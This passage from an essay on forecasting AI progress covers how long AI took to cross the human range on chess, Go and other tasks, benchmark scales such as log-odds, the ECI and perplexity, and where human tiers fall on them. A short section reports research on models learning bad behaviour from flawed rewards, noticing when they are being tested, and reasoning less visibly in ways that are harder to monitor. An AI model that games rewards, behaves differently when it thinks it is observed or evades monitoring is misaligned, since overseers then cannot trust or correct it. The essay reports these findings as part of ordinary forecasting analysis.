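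Yudkowsky accepts that people differ greatly in skill. His parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about a small-town chess player who believes that he and a visiting International Master are both in the "top tier". He gives himself a 40% chance of winning, loses badly and never understands why. Another character adds that the gap between the mathematician John von Neumann and a superintelligence could be much wider than any gap between people. That may be so, but it concerns how far AI could surpass humans, not how long it takes to cross the human range. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from tasks where AI has already done it.

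### Eight crossings

AI Impacts has published dates for when AI crossed the human range on several individual tasks. Its index page, *Range of human performance*, was last updated in October 2022 and lists no language models, so the last two rows of the table below use later results.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, about 800 Elo (1957) | above the highest human rating, 2902 Elo (2006) | 49 |
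| English draughts | beginner (about 1956) | about level with the world champion (1994) | 38 |
| Go | beginner (before 1987) | beats the top-ranked player (2017) | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner (1998) | beats a strong professional (2018) | about 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | just below eye specialists (1996) | level with eye specialists (2016) | 20 |
| Image recognition | better than untrained people (2012) | better than a trained annotator (2015) | 3 |
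| Competitive programming | bottom 5% of rated programmers (2023) | beats every team at the world finals (2025) | 2.5 |
| Competition mathematics | bottom 12% in a school contest (2023) | gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (2025) | 2.3 |

The dates in the table are less certain than they look. Chess players' Elo ratings depend on their results against one another. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 and the highest human rating at 2882. It dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Deep Blue had won its match nine years earlier, but one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player overall. An older AI Impacts estimate shows a similar pace, with chess programs rising from 1300 to 2800 in about forty years.

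AI took 38 years to cross the human range in draughts, largely because hardly anyone was working on it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start to 1956, when a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM appeared on television. After the program won a publicised game in 1962, many people wrongly concluded that computers had mastered draughts. Researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for over 25 years, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness.

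In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that Go programs had passed beginner level by 1987, so they took more than thirty years to cross the human range.

The StarCraft row ends short of superhuman play. Its endpoint, taken from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), is the victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who had finished the 2018 season around 13th. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019) considers this objection mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map. With these limits, it outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*.

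Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) reports that specialists catch 82% of cases on average and correctly clear 95% of healthy eyes. An algorithm from 1996 caught 88.4% of cases and cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, while Google's 2016 algorithm caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson says AI took about ten years to cross the human range, but the two algorithms are twenty years apart, and the first was already close to the specialists. AI systems faced harder conditions in clinics than in the test. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that a system in a trial in Thailand matched specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of the images as too poor to read.

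The image recognition row comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs on which a program gets five guesses per picture. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its untrained level on five of the researchers and their friends, whose median score was 81% correct. The upper mark comes from one annotator who had studied the categories and got 5.1% of 1,500 images wrong. Few people practise this task seriously, so nobody knows how good a talented specialist could become.

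The language-model rows both begin with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI gave it a rating of 392 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, which put it in the bottom 5% of users. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of about 2,700, higher than 99.8% of users but well below the best. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the winning team.

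In mathematics, GPT-4 scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles on a contest for American school students, but near the middle of the field on a harder contest in the same series. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though the best human contestants still scored higher. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came 14 months later. A single training run can cover a good part of the human range, as DeepSeek's did on the AIME.

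A model can also be near the top of the human range on some tasks and near the bottom on others. An editor's note added to *Superintelligence FAQ* says GPT-4 scored above 89% of people on the SAT, the law school admission test and the bar exam. The same model came near the bottom on Codeforces, so the date AI enters the human range on one task cannot be used as the date for another.

### Did the pace change at the human line?

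If human performance were a natural limit, progress should slow down around it. Chess has the longest record, but almost none of it falls below the human range, because the first complete program seems to have already played at about beginner level, though the sources are poor. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the first entry on the Swedish list as a rating of 1631 in 1984, which allows a second estimate that excludes the doubtful early ratings.

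| Period | Rating of the best program | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Within the human range, 1957–2006 | 800 to 2902 | 43 |
| Within the human range, Swedish list only, 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| Above it, 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |
| Above it, 2020–2024 | 3558 to 3586 | 6 |

After chess programs passed people, the pace of progress rose slightly compared with the full record but fell by about a fifth compared with the Swedish list alone. Both changes are small. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also finds that progress on the list was nearly linear from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, worth about four years of normal progress, came in 2008, and new test computers explain part of it.

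The real slowdown came later, when the best program was rated about 700 points above the best human. The leading program was rated 3591 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) and 3586 in November 2024, according to Adrien (2024). Because the best programs often draw, these ratings probably understate how much the programs have improved.

Other lists show higher ratings. Chessdom's *New record* reports 3707 for the program Stockfish, and Stefan Pohl Computer Chess fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 while warning that such ratings no longer correspond to human ones. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives 4101 for the top engine in a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* predicts that the nature of chess will keep every engine below 4000. The 4101 rating does not refute that prediction, because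 the variant is a different game with its own list. Switching lists partway through a trend will produce jumps that don't reflect real improvements in the engines.

ImageNet does have results from before programs entered the human range. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012, when programs passed the untrained people, and to 4.5% in 2015, when they passed the trained annotator. Each percentage point of error is harder to remove as the rate nears zero, so log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give a fairer comparison. The log-odds were ln(71.8/28.2), or 0.93, in 2010, 1.71 in 2012 and 3.06 in 2015. They rose by 0.39 a year below the human range and 0.45 a year within it.

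AI Impacts notes that progress on ImageNet continued after 2015 but more slowly. The slowdown doesn't necessarily show a ceiling at the human level, because the human mark is a single annotator's score and, with so few errors left, mistakes in the labels themselves start to matter. The most abrupt change came earlier, from a new method that happened to arrive as programs were entering the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011, and all but one did again in 2012. The exception was AlexNet, which used a type of neural network that the field soon adopted.

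In Go, progress sped up near the top of the human range. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. That score corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 360 points. Chess programs took around eight years to gain that much. Games between two related programs may exaggerate the difference, but the result shows no sign of a slowdown at human level.

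### Choosing a reference class

The eight crossings can serve, with some care, as a reference class, which is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. The base rate is how often or how quickly the event happened in that set.

Half of the tasks in the table are games, including three board games, and AI Impacts admits that the pattern may be less common elsewhere. But AI was also slow to cross the human range in detecting retinopathy, which suggests that slow crossings are not limited to games. The table also includes only tasks on which AI reached or nearly reached the top of the human range, which makes crossings look faster than they are. It leaves out tasks like robotic grasping, which, by an estimate AI Impacts cites, had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in twenty years.

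Old crossing times are probably too long, however, for a task that many laboratories care about, because companies now spend heavily on any skill where a model shows promise, whereas draughts was neglected for 25 years. These times also cover training as well as talent, since a chess beginner may be a brilliant person who has never practised. Only the upper part of the range is relevant to how long AI takes to get from expert to best. In chess, going from an International Master's rating of 2400 to the human record of 2882 takes about eight years at the Swedish list's pace.

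Recent cases are harder to count. Chess programs did not make draughts programs better, so those two crossings are fairly separate pieces of evidence. But the same general models improved at programming and mathematics together, so a forecaster who counts every exam they passed as a new case will become far too confident.

The main difference between the slow and fast crossings seems to be whether a sufficient method already existed. Work on chess, draughts, Go, StarCraft and retinopathy began long before anyone had the techniques or computers that eventually succeeded. The three fast crossings began when a powerful new method was arriving or had just arrived, and most of the remaining work was scaling it up and refining it.

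A forecaster might want to know whether AI will be better than the best researchers at inventing training methods by the end of 2031. In Epoch AI's test, the models' best result was 15% of the human method's gain. The forecaster could assume that this puts the models near the bottom of the human range, although the test included no beginners to confirm it.

The first five rows of the table form the slow class. Their median crossing time is about 30 years, which suggests a crossing in the mid-2050s. The last three rows form the fast class, in which a crossing typically took two and a half to three years, which suggests 2029. It is better to estimate the chance of a crossing within five years under each class and weight the two estimates than to average the two dates, which gives a year in the early 2040s that fits neither class.

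With so few cases, Laplace's rule of succession stops the estimates from reaching 0% or 100%:

chance = (crossings within five years + 1) / (cases + 2)

None of the five slow cases took five years or less, which gives 1/7, or 14%. All the fast cases did. Counting programming and mathematics as one case, because the same models crossed both, gives 3/4, or 75%. If *w* is the probability that the fast class is the right one, then:

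chance by the end of 2031 = 0.75*w* + 0.14(1 − *w*)

| Weight on the fast class | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |

The forecast depends more on the weight given to each class than on any correction to the dates of past crossings. General models are already improving at research tasks, laboratories have strong reasons to invest in this one, and a training run produces a measurable result, all of which favour the fast class. But attempts are expensive and feedback on research ideas is slow, as in the slow class. A weight of around 75% on the fast class seems reasonable, which makes the crossing somewhat more likely than not. Someone who thinks that invention needs a method nobody has found yet should use a much lower weight.

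## Choosing a measure that does not run out

Chess ratings can record fifty years of progress because a rating has no maximum. Most AI tests report the percentage of tasks that a system gets right, which cannot exceed 100. Percentages also distort the pace of progress near the bottom and top of the scale.

### Percentages and log-odds

Suppose one system's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% while another's rises from 10% to 12%. Both gained two points, but the first system doubled its correct answers, while the second increased its by only a fifth. Similarly, near full marks, a system that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 52% has cut them by only 4%.

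Log-odds, which the ImageNet comparison above used, bring out these differences. If *p* is the share of tasks a system gets right:

log-odds = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

A score of 50% is 0 on this scale. Higher scores are positive and lower ones negative, with no limit in either direction.

| Change in score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
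| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

Log-odds suit most tests because of how difficulty varies among the tasks. A typical test has a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. A steadily improving system therefore gains slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end, so its score traces an S-curve. Log-odds turn that curve into something close to a straight line. A system that gained exactly one unit a year would get these scores:

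| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

Someone who followed only the percentages would probably report a stalled field, then a breakthrough, then a plateau. The plateau appears because the test has few tasks left that the system can't do. The curve flattens near 100% whether progress is steady or slowing, so the flattening alone is no evidence that ability has stopped rising.

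FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can reach this stage. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it was 94%, as Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). In log-odds, the best score rose from −0.41 to 2.75, or about 3.2 units in nine months. Extending the trend of six percentage points a month would give an impossible score of 130% by March 2027. Another nine months at the same pace in log-odds would give 99.7%, or about one wrong answer on a test of a few hundred problems.

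Log-odds make better use of a test's last few points, but they can't make a saturated test useful. On a test with 300 questions, one more right answer adds about 0.013 to the log-odds when the score is near 50%. Going from 298 right answers to 299 adds 0.70, so a single lucky guess can look like months of progress. The log-odds are infinite for a perfect score and minus infinity for a score of zero.

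### Errors in the answer key

The highest possible score is often below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, is a well-known case. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which makes it impossible to score much above 93% without cheating. The test also has a floor, because random guessing among four options gets 25%. If *s* is the score, *g* the score from guessing and *c* the highest score that a system can honestly get, the log-odds become:

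adjusted log-odds = ln[(*s* − *g*) / (*c* − *s*)]

| Model | Year | MMLU score | Plain log-odds | Adjusted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | −0.25 | −0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | 2.06 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% | 2.22 | 2.98 |

With *c* at 93.5%, the adjustment more than doubles the measured gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, from 0.37 to 0.83. Some of the slowdown remains, with the adjusted gain falling from about 1.0 a year before GPT-4 to 0.4 a year after it. The result depends heavily on an error rate that nobody knows exactly. If the true maximum were 95%, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 would be 0.64, and at 92% it would be 1.19.

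The same caution applies to FrontierMath's 94%. If 5% of its official answers were wrong, the frontier score would be one point below the maximum of 95%, and the gain since the end of 2025 would be 4.9 units instead of 3.2. When the assumed error rate matters this much, the forecaster needs a harder test.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Changing to a harder test breaks the trend, because 30% on the new test is not comparable with 90% on the old one. But no single test can cover the whole range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better, while o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older and much easier test. Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describes a way to join tests of different difficulty.

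Their model, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives each AI system an ability *C*. Each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = σ[*α*(*C* − *D*)], where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is the S-curve described above. A system whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is steep, the tasks are close together in difficulty, and scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a short range of ability. The log-odds of the score are *α*(*C* − *D*).

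In a small example of the joining, models P and Q took an easy test and a hard one, while the newer model R took only the hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| Q | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| R | not taken | 88.1% |

The scale needs a zero and a unit, so we give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Abilities then equal the log-odds on that test, which are 1 for P and 2 for Q. On the hard test, P has log-odds of −4 and Q has −2. Their abilities differ by 1 and their log-odds on the hard test differ by 2, so that test's slope is 2. If *D* is the hard test's difficulty, Q's result gives −2 = 2(2 − *D*), so *D* is 3. R has log-odds of 2 on the hard test. If *C* is R's ability, then 2 = 2(*C* − 3), so *C* is 4.

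The formula predicts that R would score 98.2% on the easy test, which it never took. Ability rose by one unit from P to Q and by two from Q to R, but progress would appear to slow on a chart of easy-test scores, because Q leads P by 15 points and R would lead Q by only 10.

Real scores never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then calculated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with WinoGrande fixed at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute figures, so when abilities turn out to rise steadily over time, that trend was not built into the method.

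The ECI applies the same method to newer data in different units. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These models had abilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. A gain of 24 points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on a test with a slope of 1, and by more on a steeper test.

### Where the combined scale fails

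The ECI has no maximum, but it depends on a supply of harder tests. If a model got full marks on every test, the data would fit any ability above a certain level equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models do well on them at first. Some models must also take both old and new tests, or the two can't be put on the same scale.

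Estimates are already less certain for the highest-scoring models. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. It gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is about twice as wide and includes the scores of several rivals. Tests that can separate such models are getting harder to write, because test writers usually have to know the answers.

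A deeper problem is assuming that one number can describe a model's ability. Claude models do better than their overall ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models show the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. The single number still predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It is much less useful for forecasting an unusual ability that few of the benchmarks test.

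The choice of tests also affects the result. Ho and colleagues admit that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Their scale leaves out speed and price, so the same score counts equally whether it costs $5 or $5,000 a task.

Versions of the index can differ by as much as chess rating lists do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic released in December, reports a score of 169.9 for Fable 5 on the company's internal version of the index. That is seven points above Epoch AI's figure, or about half a year of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration, which may explain some of the difference. A forecast in ECI points should therefore name the version that will be used to resolve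 it.

### Contests and unsolved problems

Elo ratings rest on almost the same formula, with an opponent in place of a test. If players A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, A's expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives ten-to-one odds of winning, or 2.3 units of log-odds. Elo ratings require only a way to decide who won, so they also suit tasks that have no answer key, such as negotiation or debate.

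An Elo rating describes strength relative to a particular pool of players. A system that wins every game has no finite rating, just as a system with a perfect test score has no finite log-odds, so rating it requires opponents that sometimes win or draw. If the game leaves little room to improve, as in chess, frequent draws keep the ratings close together.

Elo ratings for chatbots usually come from human voters who choose the better of two answers, so the ratings share the weakness of human judges. A confident style may win more points than a right answer.

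Problems that nobody has solved can be used to measure capability beyond human performance. A simple count of solutions can mislead, because problems differ enormously in difficulty and the easiest tend to be solved first. If OpenAI's next model solved 200 of the problems left over from its October 2026 attempt, that might be a greater achievement than the earlier results on 372. The count also grows with the number of problems tried and the money spent on each.

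A success rate on a fixed list is more informative than a count. OpenAI's rate of about 9% in October is −2.3 in log-odds. But published solutions can enter the training data of later models, so each solved problem is a clean test only once. The highest achievable rate is also unknown, because some problems may have no solution that anyone could find. Counting "progress" on a problem also leaves more room for generous scoring than requiring a complete proof.

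### Perplexity as a yardstick

Training compute has no maximum either, but it has become a poor guide to ability. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, quoted by 机器之心, says that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including models that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms now get more ability from the same amount of compute, which is one reason for the interest in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

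Perplexity depends on the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 50% the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2, so lower figures are better. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers. As Yudkowsky's argument about prediction implies, scores can also keep improving well after a model surpasses the people who wrote the text.

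In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared metric for AI developers. He argues that modern AI mostly draws on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He also published OpenAI's measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that these cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

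Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then agree on the next one. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

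The perplexity scale has no point that marks human ability, so a limit on perplexity does not directly stop models from exceeding it. Someone would first have to find out which abilities appear at which loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that "transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, although Pachocki doesn't know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, so at the pace since February 2026, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around April 2027. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on this scale.

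### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he has three objections to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This is clear from the figures that 机器之心 reports.

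| Model | OpenAI's log-perplexity | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) likewise reports that three Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, despite almost three years of progress between them.

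Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, uses open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much capability improves without a change in loss. Among models that predict text equally well, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a forecast based on loss alone would miss about half of the progress. Ivanov warns that they may not, especially if a cap pushed all the effort into later training.

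Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit on loss. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could raise it at almost no cost, for example by changing how training ends or by training the model partly on a different objective. By contrast, making a model look weaker on the ECI would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to text that contains a Z.

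Kaplan also expects a cap on pre-training to push laboratories towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. Flaws in how training tasks give rewards can teach a model bad behaviour, and heavy training magnifies that behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pre-training behaved better, and misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was taking a test. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

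These last two objections concern limits more than forecasts. A forecaster who uses loss to track progress gives companies no new reason to distort the measure, at least until a limit depends on it. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would help as one part of a wider agreement, with outside auditors checking for tricks.

Comparing companies is a bigger difficulty for a forecaster. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of one in four. If the word is a single token, the loss is 1.39. If the software splits it into two tokens, the total loss is still 1.39, but the average per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models look better when loss is compared per token. The two companies also test on different data, and Kaplan compares only the shapes of their curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third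 party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can have lower perplexity if it is more confident. Suppose two models answer a set of questions with two options each. The first always assigns 60% probability to the correct option, so it gets every question right, with an average loss of 0.51. The second assigns the correct option 99% on nine questions out of ten and 1% on the tenth. It gets only 90% right, but its average loss is lower, at 0.47.

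### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it needs | When it runs out | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds on one test | an answer key with a known error rate | when only a few questions separate the best systems | training on leaked questions |
| ECI | many tests, with enough models in common | when no test is hard enough for the best models | tuning models to the tests in the index |
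| Elo rating | opponents of similar strength and a fair judge | when one side always wins or nearly every game is a draw | choosing opponents, or pleasing the voters |
| Open problems solved | a fixed list and a way to check solutions | when the remaining problems are unsolvable | choosing easy problems and counting partial results |
| Perplexity | unseen text, with the same text and units for every model | when only the randomness in the text is left, at an unknown level | worsening the loss without reducing ability |

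A forecast about a particular task should use log-odds on a hard test of that task, or Elo if the task is a contest. The ECI is the best choice for a forecast of general ability, because it covers many models over several years and includes the gains from reinforcement learning. Perplexity works better as an early signal alongside it, since developers can measure it before the later training begins. A much faster fall in loss, like the one in 2026, is a reason to widen the upper end of an ECI forecast. Cotra and Denain's seven-fold figure does not justify a seven-fold increase in the forecast, because the ECI did not speed up nearly as much over the same months.

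## Placing people on the scale

Log-odds and the ECI can keep rising after AI passes the best people, but neither shows where people fall on the scale. A reader can't tell from an ECI score of 150 whether a system is level with a student or a professor. Forecasters have added people to such scales in two main ways. They enter groups of people into the benchmark model as if they were AI systems, or they rate tasks by how long people take to do them.

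### People as test-takers

The model behind the ECI calculates ability from test scores and the difficulty of the tests, and the same calculation works for people. In the small example above, the hard test had a difficulty of 3, so a group of chemists who averaged 50% on it would have an ability of 3. That would place them between model Q at 2 and model R at 4, even though they never took the easy test.

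The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people on the scale using human scores from published studies, and sorted those scores into tiers. Average Humans are mostly crowd workers, Skilled Generalists are educated people working outside their own field, and Domain Experts typically have or are working towards a PhD in the subject. Top Performers are exceptional individuals.

| Test-taker | Ability | Rough ECI equivalent |
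|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | 96 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | 120 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | 144 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 | 150 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | 154 |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | 191 |

The last column converts ability to ECI points, with GPT-5 set at 150 and 24 points per unit of ability. The conversion is approximate because adding people and removing tests changes every estimate. GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' original fit.

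On these figures, frontier models passed Average Humans in late 2022, Skilled Generalists in early 2024 and Domain Experts in 2025. Top Performers were still 1.72 units ahead of GPT-5, so their odds of success would be 5.6 times as high on a test with a slope of 1. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, would also score below Top Performers.

Most tiers are based on two to four scores. The Skilled Generalists' MATH score of 40% comes from a single computer science PhD student. The Top Performer tier has only two scores, one from the top player on GeoBench and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on the MATH benchmark. A forecast that AI will reach "Top Performer level" on this scale is therefore largely a forecast that it will match these two people's scores.

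One reader objected that AI cannot have passed average people, generalists and experts when all of them are still employable. The lab replied that its scale measures accuracy on closed-ended technical questions, and that experts had taken these tests and done worse than the leading models. People can remain employable even if models outscore them on these tests, since few jobs consist of answering such questions.

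### Why the lab dropped eight benchmarks

The lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense and simple visual reasoning. With those included, Average Humans ranked above both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts.

This happened because the model estimates a test's difficulty mostly from AI systems' scores, so it overestimates people's ability when a test is easier for them than for AI. Suppose that systems with an ability of 2 score 50% on a common-sense test with a slope of 1, so the test has a difficulty of 2. If ordinary people score 84%, their log-odds are 1.66 and the model puts their ability at 3.66, well above the Domain Experts' 2.54.

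Missing scores made the problem worse. Researchers had tested ordinary people mostly on tasks people find easy, and Skilled Generalists almost entirely on hard science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Skilled Generalists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. When the lab filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the Average Human, but the Average Human still ranked higher than seemed right.

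Removing the eight tests restored the expected order, but those were the tests on which people do best compared with AI, so the remaining scale overstates AI's ability relative to people's. Scoring different kinds of ability separately would be a better remedy.

### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a version with four skills. Each test-taker has four abilities, *C₁* to *C₄*. Each test has a difficulty *D*, a score *g* that guessing would earn, and four weights that show how much each skill counts:

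expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × σ(*w₁C₁* + *w₂C₂* + *w₃C₃* + *w₄C₄* − *D*)

A strong skill can make up for a weak one, because the formula adds them together. The lab also tried a version in which a test requires all its skills at once, but that calculation did not converge.

The lab had nine human tiers, including two for high-school students, and a large table of models and tests. Only 6% of the cells in the table contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Very different sets of abilities could explain so few scores equally well, so the lab added assumptions. Domain Experts had to be at least as good as Skilled Generalists at every skill, and a committee had to be at least as good as its members. The lab also assumed that each new model was probably better than its predecessor in the same family, though the scores could outweigh this assumption. The final version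 was much better than a one-skill version at predicting held-out scores.

| Skill | Typical tests | Where the best models stood at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human tier |
| Agentic work (long tasks using tools) | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | past the lower tiers, and about level with Skilled Generalists |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | probably above Average Humans, but below experts |
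| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | below people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

The scientific result is the best supported, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Every model on that scale since 2023 is above the human tiers because high scores on the tests depend on broad recall. On WMDP Chemistry, a multiple-choice test, people with chemistry PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. No chemist knows all of chemistry, and a chemist's job does not require it.

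The puzzle result depends heavily on the lab's assumptions. The lab lists no scores for Domain Experts on either ARC test, so their position on the scale comes largely from the rule that experts are at least as good as generalists. The result was also soon out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in early September, which suggests that models have since closed much or all of that gap.

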